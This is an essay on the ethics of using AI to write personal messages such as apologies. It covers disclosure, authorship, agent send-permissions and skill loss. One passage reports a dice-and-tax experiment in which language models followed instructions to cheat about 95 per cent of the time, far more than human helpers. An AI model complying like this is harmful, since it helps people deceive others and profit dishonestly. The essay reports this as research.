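*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a series of 13 studies in which people trusted others less for disclosing their use of AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and less still when a third party exposed it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, didn't prevent the loss of trust. The research mostly concerns work, and exposure by a colleague may differ from a friend's gradual realisation that a message was written with AI.

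Even if Helen thinks only of herself, what she should do depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of each loss. Suppose that she loses 10 points of Colin's trust if she tells him and 25 if she gets caught. She can expect to lose less by hiding it as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10 ÷ 25, or 40 per cent. If she puts that chance at 5 per cent, her expected loss from hiding it is only 1.25 points. Molnar calls this imbalance a "moral dilemma", since secret users can enjoy the benefits of AI with almost no risk of detection.

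The risk of discovery grows with repeated use. If Helen lets a chatbot write 20 messages to Colin, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of discovery, the chance that he catches her at least once is about 64 per cent. He might then doubt the other 19, as well as messages she wrote herself. A single early admission that she often uses AI might have done her less harm.

People also seem to misjudge how they would react to an admission of AI use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), asked 547 people to read a work email or social media post in favour of remote working. They told each participant that the sender had written it alone, refined it with AI or left it entirely to AI. Participants later rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. They rated the effect a disclosure would have on their view of a text at 4.17 on average, where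 4 meant no difference. Yet participants who believed that AI had written the whole message trusted the sender much less.

Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox, because people want honesty and then penalise it. But the amount of help matters. Trust in a sender who had used AI only to refine the message was not significantly lower than trust in one who had used none for the work email, although it was for the social media post. The question about disclosure referred to AI that "helps" someone to write, so participants may have pictured light editing and predicted their reaction to that fairly well.

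### Readers and writers disagree

Helen and Colin may also disagree about whether there is anything to disclose. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of somebody using AI to write. Some participants imagined being the writer and others the reader, and all said whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI.

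The writers' odds of saying yes to disclosure were 79.7 per cent lower than the readers'. This is a difference in odds, not in the percentage of people who said yes. For example, if 70 per cent of readers wanted disclosure in some situation, about 32 per cent of writers would.

Fang and colleagues also varied how people used the AI. Both readers and writers saw more need for disclosure when the writer had copied the AI's text directly or couldn't have produced something similar without it. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, which is surprising because effort strongly affects readers' opinion of the sender. Readers may think less of a writer for being lazy without thinking the writer has to disclose it.

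Readers and writers differed most over how disclosure should depend on who led the writing. Readers wanted disclosure more when the writer had given the AI little direction, while writers, if anything, wanted it less. The headline gap of 79.7 per cent applies to these cases, and in the same statistical model it almost disappears when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. Helen's nine-word request gave the chatbot hardly any direction, so Colin would most want to know about the AI in a case like hers, and she would be least likely to think of telling him.

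Fang and colleagues suggest that writers give themselves too much credit and so underestimate the AI's part. People may also trust their own motives more than other people's. In a survey of people in Britain and the United States, Purcell and colleagues (2023) found that respondents considered secret use less acceptable than open use and expected others to use AI irresponsibly. Helen may be sure she used the chatbot only to find the right words, yet suspect that a friend who did the same doesn't care.

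Fang's study covered situations such as job applications, tutorials and stories, but not private messages, and the purpose of the text made no significant difference. Friends might expect more openness from each other than strangers do, or they might find a formal disclosure absurd.

### Is there a general duty to disclose?

The strongest reason to expect disclosure is that only the sender can provide it. Colin can't reliably detect AI, and he may use the message to decide how much to trust Helen, what to tell her and whether to forgive her. If Helen has also had a chatbot interpret his texts, as in the covert triad, he has an interest in knowing that she shared his words with it.

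Disclosure could also protect people who write for themselves. Suppose that the senders of 15 of the 20 AI drafts among Colin's 100 messages said so. Only five of the other 85 messages, or about 6 per cent, would be AI drafts, so he could trust those 85 more. But the five senders who kept quiet would also benefit from that extra trust, so disclosure by most people makes deception easier for the rest. Nobody can enforce a duty to disclose between friends. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could enforce a strict rule through the threat of exposure, but a friend who ran every message through a detector would damage the friendship in another way and would often be wrong.

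A general duty to disclose AI use would also cover too much. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman point out that a notice hardly seems necessary on every message written with autocorrect, smart replies or translation, and that people largely ignore standard notices. Colin can't tell from a bare "written with AI" label whether the chatbot fixed an apostrophe or invented Helen's regrets. The duty could also force people to reveal their dyslexia or poor English to everyone they write to, and lose trust as a result.

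A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. Helen should tell Colin if he would otherwise draw a false conclusion about something that matters to him, such as whether she chose to admit that she could have swapped her shift. She needn't mention help with spelling or with wording a point she had already decided to make. The test requires judgment, and Fang's results suggest that senders will tend to judge in their own favour. Helen could correct for that by asking herself whether, if Colin had sent her the same message, she would want to know about the AI's help.

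If Colin asks her directly whether she wrote it, the objections to a general duty to disclose no longer apply, because he has shown that it matters to him and she can explain exactly what the chatbot did. She might say that she got the wording from a chatbot, but that the part about the shift is true and she is ashamed of it. Colin may still think less of her, but if she says she wrote it all herself, he will have to forgive her for lying as well as for missing the funeral.

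## Whether delegated words can apologise or promise, and who answers for them

Suppose Helen tells Colin about the chatbot, and he replies that she still hasn't apologised. He means that an apology is something a person has to do, and that she had a machine do it. He isn't criticising her style or accusing her of lying.

A text about what time to meet only passes on information, so it doesn't matter who worded it as long as the time is right. Apologies, promises and break-ups also change the relationship between two people. So we need to ask what such a message needs in order to work, and whether Helen can supply it when she didn't write the words herself.

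### What an apology has to do

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the best-known account of such acts in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one. Austin distinguished two ways this can go wrong. In a misfire, the act doesn't happen at all, as when a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and shouts out a name. In an abuse, the act happens but in bad faith, so someone who promises with no intention of keeping their word has still promised.

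Colin thinks that Helen's apology misfired. Helen might answer that it was hollow at worst, and not even that, because she really is sorry.

John Searle set out the conditions for a promise in *Speech Acts* (1969). For Helen's "I'll come round on Sunday" to be a promise to Colin, it must be about something she will do, he must want her to do it, and it must not be obvious that she would have done it anyway. She must also mean the words to put her under an obligation, and the promise is sincere only if she intends to come. Searle later classed apologies as expressives, which express a feeling about something that both sides take for granted. When Helen says "I'm sorry I missed the funeral", she expresses regret about an absence Colin already knows about.

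An apology is always for something, and moral philosophers usually expect the person apologising to identify it correctly. In *I Was Wrong* (2008), Nick Smith describes a full or "categorical" apology, in which the offender gives an accurate account of what happened, accepts the blame, regrets it, and undertakes to make amends and not do it again. He accepts that most everyday apologies fall short of this but can still be worth having.

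The chatbot's sentence, "Work kept me away", falls far short of a full apology. It is an excuse in the sense Austin described in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), because it admits that something was bad while denying full responsibility for it. Even if Helen is truly sorry when she sends it, she has apologised only for being absent, not for failing to ask for the day off.

| What the apology needs | Helen knows what she did, AI words it | AI works out what she did wrong | Agent sends it unread |
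|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises the wrong | Yes | Only if the draft makes her see it | No |
| She accepts the blame for it | Yes, if the draft keeps her admission | Only for what the AI found | No |
| She regrets it | Yes | Perhaps, but perhaps something else | Perhaps, but the message doesn't come from her regret |
| She commits herself to act differently | Yes, if she means that line | Yes, but she may not know what to change | No, though Colin may hold her to it |

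### When the AI also works out what was wrong

The first case in the table is the easiest to defend, because the draft only has to express what Helen has already admitted to herself.

Suppose instead that Helen pastes in the whole conversation and asks, "Colin's being off with me. What did I do?" The conversation shows that she missed the funeral and took three days to write, so the chatbot drafts an apology for both. It can't include the shift, because nobody has mentioned it. Helen might find the draft convincing and regret her slowness, which bothers Colin much less than the shift does.

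Telling the chatbot about the shift doesn't fully solve the problem. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people can know an act is wrong because a reliable source told them, without understanding why. Someone who understands why can give the reasons and apply them to similar cases. Helen might accept the chatbot's verdict on trust, as she would a weather forecast. If Colin then arranges a memorial on another working day and she again doesn't ask for time off, she never understood what she was apologising for.

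There is nothing wrong with needing to be told what we have done. Friends often tell us, and we apologise better for it. Helen could check whether she has understood by closing the draft and trying to tell Colin, in a sentence or two, what she is sorry for. If she can't, she hasn't yet recognised what she would be apologising for by sending it.

Other messages need less from the sender. "It's over" ends a relationship if the sender has decided to end it, even if a chatbot wrote the message, though that may be unkind. People can usually make promises in someone else's words too. Couples marry using vows written centuries ago, and those vows still bind them. Consoling someone depends more on the recipient, since Helen can't comfort Colin just by saying that she is comforting him. A chatbot's words might comfort him as well as hers would until he learned where they came from, as seems to have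 happened to Koko's users.

### Can endorsing a draft make it an apology?

A defender of AI drafts can say that Helen makes the words hers by endorsing them. When a prime minister reads out a speechwriter's apology for a massacre, the government has apologised. Worshippers who read from the Book of Common Prayer that "we have left undone those things which we ought to have done" seem to be making their own confession, even though someone else wrote it in the sixteenth century. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued similarly that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, wherever it came from. Perhaps the same is true of sentences, and Helen only has to read "I didn't ask" and endorse it.

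These examples are only partly like Helen's case. A prime minister apologises as the holder of an office, often for something that happened before they were born, so their private feelings matter less. The confession is deliberately general, so everyone in the church can say the same line while silently thinking of what they left undone, but Colin needs Helen to tell him what she left undone.

The opposing view is that finding the words is part of facing the wrong. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that putting a feeling into words partly shapes it, so Helen may not know whether she is sorry until she has worded her admission. She also has to hold the thought "I could have swapped my shift" in her mind as she types it, and decide not to delete it.

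But people can face up to a wrong without writing the apology themselves. Helen might lie awake over what she did, or admit it to her sister, and only then ask for help with the message. People also write their own apologies without facing what they did, such as "sorry if you were upset". Requiring original wording would rule out Helen's apology and allow the evasive one.

So the defender is right that endorsement can turn borrowed words into an apology, but only if Helen is prepared to answer for each claim in the draft and for what it leaves out. Reading the draft and liking it isn't enough. This is harder than it sounds, because people easily approve a draft when nothing in it looks wrong. Helen can face what she did without writing the sentence herself, but writing it makes what she did harder to avoid.

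### Whether Colin forgives her

Even if an apology is philosophically sound, the recipient may not accept it. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which people considered a conflict at work and an apology for it. When the person apologising had chosen to use AI communication tools, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Voluntarily disclosing the use of these tools didn't help.

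The one exception was that choosing only one of three available tools did not make the apology seem less authentic. Glikson and Asscher suggest that limited use signals a smaller gap between what the person first meant and what the message finally says. That fits the idea that Helen can get help with the wording if she supplies the admission. But the number of tools used is a rough guide to how much of the apology came from the person, since a single tool can correct one verb or write the whole thing. Colleagues who don't share a first language may also have good reasons, which Helen lacks, for using such tools.

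Making the apology warmer may not solve the problem. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* describes an experiment in which 464 people read either a warm or a businesslike apology. Those who were told that AI had written it reacted more negatively and found it less sincere than those who were told a person had. Tone influenced how much being told that AI wrote it affected trust and forgiveness. But the experiment dealt with crisis communication, where people expect a prepared statement, and Colin would probably be less tolerant of one.

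### Blaming the AI

If the message goes badly, Helen may be tempted to say that the chatbot wrote the part that upset him. An early experiment gives some reason to think this could work. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students at an American university chat with someone they took for another student. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Allo, a now-discontinued Google app that offered smart replies.

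After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The partner either went along with the student's choices or blocked every agreement with lines such as "No it's not" and "What were you thinking?" The students then assigned percentages of responsibility for the outcome, and those in the Allo groups could assign some to the AI. The researchers analysed 98 of the chats, excluding those with unusual language.

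| Outcome and app | Partner | Student | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, WhatsApp | 83.5% | 16.5% | Not an option |
| Failed, Allo | 64.0% | 20.1% | 15.8% |
| Succeeded, WhatsApp | 48.2% | 51.8% | Not an option |
| Succeeded, Allo | 47.5% | 48.3% | 4.3% |

The AI's share here is 100 minus the other two averages. A few students must have blamed it heavily, because the average for failed chats drops to 7.5 per cent if we leave out the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. When the chat succeeded, the AI's share by that measure was small enough to be due to chance. Students also trusted an uncooperative partner more when they had used Allo (3.04 against 1.92 on the study's scale).

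Hohenstein and Jung borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who used it for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, took nearly all the blame for its accident, although a badly designed control interface had contributed. Hohenstein and Jung used the term almost the other way round, for a machine that takes some of the blame for a person's behaviour, as happened in the lifeboat experiment.

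The AI didn't deserve any blame, since the partner never used a smart reply. The students couldn't know that, and the partner's lines came from a collection of smart replies that the researchers had used in earlier work, so they may have sounded automatic. Another possible explanation is that only the Allo groups could blame a third party, and people tend to assign some blame to every option they are given. That doesn't explain why only the partner's share of the blame fell, and not the student's own, but with about 24 students in each group, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. WhatsApp and Allo also differed in more than their smart replies.

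A ten-minute argument with a stranger is also very different from a funeral, and Hohenstein and Jung themselves call for studies of friends and of slower exchanges such as email. Colin could shift some of the blame to the chatbot only if he knew about it, and finding out would give him other reasons to be annoyed. "The chatbot put that" is another excuse in Austin's sense, which might explain how the sentence got into the message, but Helen still sent it.

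### Getting a lie without asking for one

Delegation may also make Helen less honest. She would hesitate to type "there was no way I could get out of work", because it is a lie. Asking a chatbot to "make it sound less bad" is easier, and if the draft contains the same lie, she can tell herself she never asked for it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with dice. In the first study, 597 people each saw ten rolls in private and earned more for higher reported numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program in one of three ways, which differed in how openly they had to ask it to cheat if they wanted it to.

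| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell even when people had to spell out each false report, but it fell most when they could just turn a dial towards profit. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly so as not to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without reproaching themselves.

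A written request to a chatbot turned out to be more like the explicit rules than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions, by their writers' own description, asked for some cheating. People asked human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Helen's nine-word prompt is therefore probably less of a temptation than the dial. A button marked "warmer" or "more tactful" is more like the dial, because she can press it without saying what she wants the message to hide.

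The helpers' behaviour differed much more than the requests did. When told to cheat as much as possible, four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95 per cent of the time in the dice task and 60 per cent in a similar test about declaring income for tax. Human helpers complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. Current models may behave differently. But the comparison suggests that, by not asking a friend, Helen gives up a helper who might refuse to write that she couldn't get out of work.

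The evidence on dice and taxes doesn't show that people lie more in apologies they delegate. Nobody in these experiments had to meet the person they had deceived, while Helen will see Colin again and he may know someone at her work. After trying the task both ways, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future than delegate it.

### What agents may send

So far, Helen has pressed send herself. AI agents can also send messages, and the companies that make them have set different rules for when the agents must ask first.

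Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users decide whether it can only read their email or also send it, and it checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate agent called Sentinel controls what leaves the system and can allow an action, block it or pass it to the user for approval. Meta also promises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Under these rules, Muse should check with Helen before it sends an email to Colin, although Meta doesn't specify whether she would have to open the full text before approving it.

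OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. The 29 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduces its agents, called dots, with instructions for users to connect the apps a dot needs and "define what it can do on its own". Users can review its work and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes an OpenAI example in which a dot detected that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he had approved it. A dot can also text its owner, but it can't use that feature to text anyone else.

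OpenAI says that sending an email or message through an app connected to ChatGPT may need extra review. Users can approve a single action or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow", which lets later actions go ahead without repeated prompts.

 OpenAI adds that a saved approval doesn't override its other safety protections. Dots may follow different rules.

The clearest example for Helen is a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, draft and send texts through Apple Messages on a Mac. By default, she must approve both the message and its recipients. But she can choose "Always allow sending to this chat", and iClarified (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this removes her final review. Even if she hasn't switched the confirmation off, it may fail to appear, which OpenAI lists as a known issue for tasks with full access to the computer, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send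 your Apple Messages on Mac*. Colin would have no way of knowing about these settings. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the people he texts would never be notified if he installed the plugin.

### Approving once and meaning each message

Helen can endorse what a message says if she reads it before approving it. But if she chooses "Always allow" for Colin's chat, she approves only a way of sending messages, because she can't endorse sentences that nobody has written yet.

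For some messages, a general permission is enough. If a manager lets an assistant accept invitations and the assistant accepts one for Thursday, the host can fairly expect the manager to turn up. Similarly, if Helen's agent tells Colin that she will come round on Sunday, he is entitled to rely on it. By Searle's conditions she may not have promised, because she didn't intend to take on that obligation. But she set up the arrangement that led him to expect her, so she owes him a visit or a prompt explanation.

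An apology can't work this way. Suppose Helen gave her permission in August and missed the funeral in October. She can't have acknowledged in August something she hadn't yet done. If the agent finds the funeral in her calendar and sends Colin four moving paragraphs, he has received the text of an apology, but Helen hasn't apologised. She can still apologise by reading the message afterwards, finding that she means it and telling him so, but she would also have to tell him that she hadn't seen it before it was sent.

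She also has to answer for what the agent sends, though not always as she would if she had written it herself. If it sends Colin something callous, he can fairly blame her for letting software write to a grieving friend unsupervised, but he would be wrong to conclude that she holds the callous view. If she had left the confirmation on and it never appeared, much of the blame belongs to the company. Colin may not make these distinctions, because he sees a cruel message with Helen's name on it. She could then become a moral crumple zone in Elish's original sense, taking all the blame for a system she only partly controlled.

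## Whether AI help builds or replaces the ability to communicate

Helen and Colin may have their next hard conversation in his kitchen, where she can't consult a chatbot. If AI has worded all her difficult messages for a year, she could be badly out of practice. But she could also have learned from the drafts how to admit a fault without making excuses.

Some people use a machine in every conversation and aren't practising to do without it. For example, a man who can't speak or move his hands types with his eyes, and a device reads out the words.

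AI help can teach a skill, replace it, or let people do something they otherwise couldn't. All three can produce equally good messages, so we can't tell from the messages which one is happening.

### Telling the three apart

| What the help does | What happens to the person's own ability | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | It grows, and lasts when the AI is gone | Without AI, they write better than similar people who never had it |
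| Replaces | It fades or never develops | Without AI, they write worse than those people |
| Enables | It may not change | They say more of what they want to say, and recognise it as theirs |

To test whether AI help teaches people to write, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who write without it. Suppose they pick half of 200 students at random to write their emails with AI for six months, while the rest write without it. Every student writes one email without AI at the start and another at the end, and judges mark them out of ten. Both groups start at an average of 5. The students without AI finish at 6.5 and the AI users at 5.5. The AI users improved only a third as much as they would have without AI, but researchers who tested only them would see the improvement and conclude that AI teaches writing.

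Research on messages has mostly relied on weaker evidence, such as interviews and people's own reports of what they learned.

### The steps that vanish

The most detailed account of how AI could replace the ability to communicate concerns students' emails to their teachers. Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, interviewed twelve students at several North American universities. The students listed the people they wrote to and the channels they used. They used AI for 62 of the 80 combinations of person and channel that involved teaching or administrative staff, but for only 6 of the 30 that involved other students. They used it for high-stakes messages, such as asking for an extension or explaining a missed deadline. They also used it because they doubted their own writing.

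Ren and Cho then drew two models of how a student writes such an email. One shows AI at its most involved, when it works out what to say as well as how to word it. The other shows the student writing alone. It combines the students' accounts with a standard theory in which writers plan, draft and review in loops.

| Step | Student alone | With AI at its most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what to ask for | Before and during drafting | In the prompt, if at all |
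| Drafting | The student | The AI |
| Checking | Is the point clear? Do the tone and format suit? | Does it look like AI? Does it sound like me? |
| When a check fails | Finds an example and learns from it | Cuts or swaps the sentence |
| After a good reply | More confident in their own writing | More confident in the AI |

The fourth row matters most for learning. A student who isn't sure how to ask for an extension might look up an email that a friend sent last term, and will know a little more next time. A student with an AI draft deletes the line that sounds wrong without learning what to write instead. The AI also writes to a generic professor rather than the one who will read the message, much as Helen's chatbot wrote to a generic bereaved friend.

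Ren and Cho fear a spiral in which people who lack confidence delegate their writing to AI, lose practice, and so remain unconfident. They predict that heavy users will still recognise a good email but will become less able to write one. Researchers could test this by asking people both to judge emails and to write them.

Ren and Cho's interviews support only the first step, that students delegate because they doubt themselves. The rest is an inference that nobody has yet shown to be true. Ren and Cho say that testing it would take evidence from following students over time, "which we do not have". Their analysis is also preliminary and covers only six of the twelve interviews.

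The comparison is also a little unfair to AI because it sets the heaviest kind of AI use against a conscientious student who looks things up. Without AI, plenty of students would copy a template word for word, or send the bad email and never learn why it annoyed anyone. And a student who reads an AI draft, closes it and writes their own version has done roughly what the conscientious student does with a friend's old email.

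Unlike the students, Helen learned to write to friends long ago, and most of her texts to Colin are probably still her own, so her ordinary writing is unlikely to suffer much. Serious apologies are different because people write so few of them. If she owes someone a real apology once every two years and has AI write three in a row, she loses six years of practice.

### What studies of essays can add

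People who worry that relying on AI erodes communication skills often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But only 18 people returned for a later session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Connectivity during a task also doesn't measure what someone can do afterwards, and other researchers have criticised the small sample and the analysis of the brain recordings. The study provides very little evidence about whether people who use AI for personal messages, such as apologies, lose the ability to write their own.

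The kind of AI help may matter more than the amount. In a pilot study by Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, Korean undergraduates wrote argumentative essays with AI help on ideas, sentences, both or neither. Confidence in writing rose among students who had help only with ideas and fell among those who had help only with sentences. It stayed high and steady among those who had both, but they also showed signs of feeling less ownership of their essays.

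These results are exploratory, and they measure confidence, not skill. The students with full help may have been confident in the AI, as Ren and Cho would expect. Help with ideas may best preserve Helen's confidence as a writer, but it could be the worst kind of help for an apology. A student who gets ideas from an AI still practises writing, which is most of what the essay is for. If Helen asks an AI what she should be sorry for, she hands over the part of the apology that only she can do.

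### Learning from advice

In AI-guided communication, the person does the writing. *From Content to Strategy*, by Wan and Hwang, reports interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, who had used AI in this way. At work they were happy to let it write polite messages. With friends, partners and relatives, they generally disliked its machine-like wording and wanted its view of the situation instead. They usually asked it to analyse the problem first, then to suggest an approach or help them rehearse.

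Several said they had learned from this. Maggie, a teacher, noticed that the AI always showed empathy first, then explained why it understood her, and then made suggestions. She began to do something similar, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view. Jimmy said he could now handle similar situations alone. Coco had lost all her money in a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested that they were worried about her. When she later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has confided in them more since.

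About half of the participants thought AI had improved their relationships, and they tended to use it less over time. Those who saw little effect mostly kept using it. Wan and Hwang call this a self-limiting dynamic, in which good advice gradually reduces the need for more. Ren and Cho's spiral is the opposite pattern, but both could be right, since Wan and Hwang's finding concerns advice about people the user knows well and Ren and Cho's concerns finished emails to professors.

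Using AI less is weak evidence of learning, though. Jimmy had relied on AI while courting a woman who is now his girlfriend, so he may have fewer questions. Some participants cut back because the AI's constant encouragement made them wary of depending on it, which shows self-control rather than skill. Researchers would have to see how people handle a new quarrel without help to tell these explanations apart.

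The gains in empathy are also self-reported, and Wan and Hwang didn't interview the parents or partners. The AI had no direct contact with Coco's parents, so its charitable reading of them was a guess, though apparently a good one. But a user who learns always to assume good intentions will sometimes be wrong, and a few participants suspected that the AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems. For example, if Colin meant "Hope work was ok" as a dig, Helen needs to notice that he is hurt.

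Coco also had doubts. "With AI I sound like I am" good at communicating, she said, then asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether people would accept her if she stopped using it. Another participant feared that if everyone took the same advice, nobody would have their own way of solving problems. Personal writing can lose some of its style when AI rewrites it, and these users worried that their behavior might become uniform too.

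Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they would take it as a sign of effort if somebody consulted AI about how to talk to them. One of them, Kelly, almost cried when she found out that her mother had done so. The British participants in Claessens and colleagues' experiments were far less kind, and judged people more harshly even for using AI only for ideas. But Wan and Hwang's interviewees were young and had all consulted AI in this way themselves, so they may be unusually sympathetic.

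### A second language, or dyslexia

Suppose that Marta, another friend of Colin's who missed the funeral, can't write good English as Helen can. She knows what she wants to tell him and could say it movingly in Polish, but the best she can manage in English is "Sorry I not come, very bad of me." If she writes the message in Polish and a chatbot translates it, Colin learns much more about what she thinks than he would from her own English.

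*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined job applicants who gained access to an AI tool that writes cover letters. Those who had written poorly tailored letters before improved more than those who had written good ones, so the gap between them narrowed. The paper describes the tool as a substitute for existing writing ability. That might be a loss for an employer looking for good writers, but people who receive personal messages usually aren't choosing between the senders based on how well they write.

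Unlike Helen, Marta may not notice if the English version makes her sound formal and impersonal. The translation lets her communicate now, but she gets less practice in English than if she had struggled through the message herself, unless she compares the translation with her own attempt and keeps a phrase or two for next time.

Dyslexia causes a similar problem with checking. In *LaMPost*, Goodman and colleagues (2022) built an email tool on an early Google language model and tried it with 19 adults with dyslexia. The participants liked having it rewrite a passage or suggest a subject line, but the researchers concluded that such models might not yet be accurate enough for people with dyslexia. Models have improved a lot since then, but a long draft could still be unhelpful to someone who finds reading tiring, because they have to read all of it to find any mistakes.

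### Autistic adults and the work of fitting in

Autistic people often have to work out unwritten social rules that others take for granted, and asking colleagues can be risky. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic people asked a GPT-4 chatbot and a person posing as a chatbot their own questions about difficulties at work. Nine preferred GPT-4, and nine wanted to keep using it. Participants valued being able to ask anything without fear of reprisal. Many had relied on friends and family, even though this had sometimes hurt them.

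A job coach who specialises in supporting autistic and other neurodivergent people was less impressed. She thought the chatbot made unfounded assumptions, including that the user wasn't autistic. In one example from Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024), someone asked how to make friends, and the chatbot suggested walking up to people and talking to them, which many autistic people find uncomfortable. The participants' preference therefore doesn't show that they learned anything useful. But few autistic workers have a coach, so without the chatbot most would have to ask a reluctant colleague or have nobody to ask.

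*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some pasted puzzling messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant. Others had it soften their own messages. One wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only a vague answer about "later", and ChatGPT turned this into a calm explanation of the fault and a request that the colleague take the lead. Another used ChatGPT "to sound less like an AI", to avoid being wrongly suspected of letting AI write for them.

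One user in the posts also describes losing ability in a way that closely matches Ren and Cho's spiral. They used ChatGPT more and more because the results were good, until they "couldn't even send an email" without asking it what to say. They called this the "ultimate masking". Masking means suppressing autistic traits to fit in, and it takes a lot of effort. The user no longer had to make that effort, but felt that other people were now dealing with an algorithm. Ma and colleagues don't report how many others had the same experience.

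People masked in text messages before chatbots existed. An autistic participant in *TwIPS* (2024), a study of a texting app with built-in AI, rewrote every message that called for it. Another warned that if you copy somebody else's manner, people will "always interact with you that way". For these writers, AI takes over work that already made them sound less like themselves, which may make masking easier to bear but also harder to stop.

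Most of these tools leave all the adapting to the autistic person. *NeuroBridge* (2025) objects to this and uses AI to help non-autistic people understand how autistic people express themselves. If Colin knew that a friend's two-word reply wasn't a snub, the friend wouldn't need a chatbot to make it longer.

### Talking through a device

The case for AI help is strongest among people who use speech-generating devices, which speak the words they type or select. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some device users manage only two. Helen could say "I could have swapped my shift and I didn't ask" in about four seconds. At two words a minute, it would take five minutes, and Colin might have changed the subject or left by then.

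Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, tested SpeakFaster, a system that shortens this wait. The user types the first letter of each word, and a language model offers five sentences that fit the letters and the conversation so far. For example, typing "ishpitb" might bring up "I saw him play in the bedroom", which takes 29 keystrokes to type in full. If the right sentence isn't there, the user can spell out part of a word, or pick a nearly right sentence and replace the wrong word.

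In a simulation, an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48 of every 100 keystrokes, and SpeakFaster saved 66. An ideal user would therefore need about a third fewer keystrokes with SpeakFaster. (The abstract gives a larger figure, 57 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these results.)

Saving keystrokes doesn't always save time. Nineteen people without disabilities tried the system on a phone and were no faster overall, because reading the options took up the time they saved. Each keystroke took them about half a second. A man with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, took between three and a half and five seconds to type a letter with his eyes, so each letter he skipped saved him much more time.

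| Eye-typing user | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, scripted conversation | 4.05 words a minute | 6.54 |
| First man, unscripted conversation | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man | 8.1 | 10.4 |

These are large gains for the two men, but the evidence is limited. The first man's unscripted result could be due to chance. The second man's usual speed was measured over six months of everyday conversation, while his speed with SpeakFaster was measured on 27 phrases in test dialogues with a researcher. Even the fastest speed is far below that of speech.

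In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 people who use communication devices try AI suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. The participants thought the suggestions could save them physical and mental effort as well as time, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

For these people, we should compare what they can say with the help to what they could say without it, which for many device users is a word or two, or nothing before the conversation moves on. The man who types seven letters and lets a model supply the rest has said what he meant to say, sooner and with less strain. A rule that treats all delegation as loss would wrongly conclude that he has lost most of his sentence. Testing him without the device would be just as misleading, because it would measure his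 paralysis.

Waiting for perfect wording can also mean missing the moment to speak. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in conversation as being able to take part on time, remain the author and stay recognisable as oneself, and notes that full control over wording often conflicts with timing. In research for *Why So Serious?* (2024), some device users accepted less control so that they could make a joke while it was still funny. The paper also warns that heavy reliance on AI completions may make it harder to say the unpredictable things that jokes usually depend on.

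### The authorship problem remains

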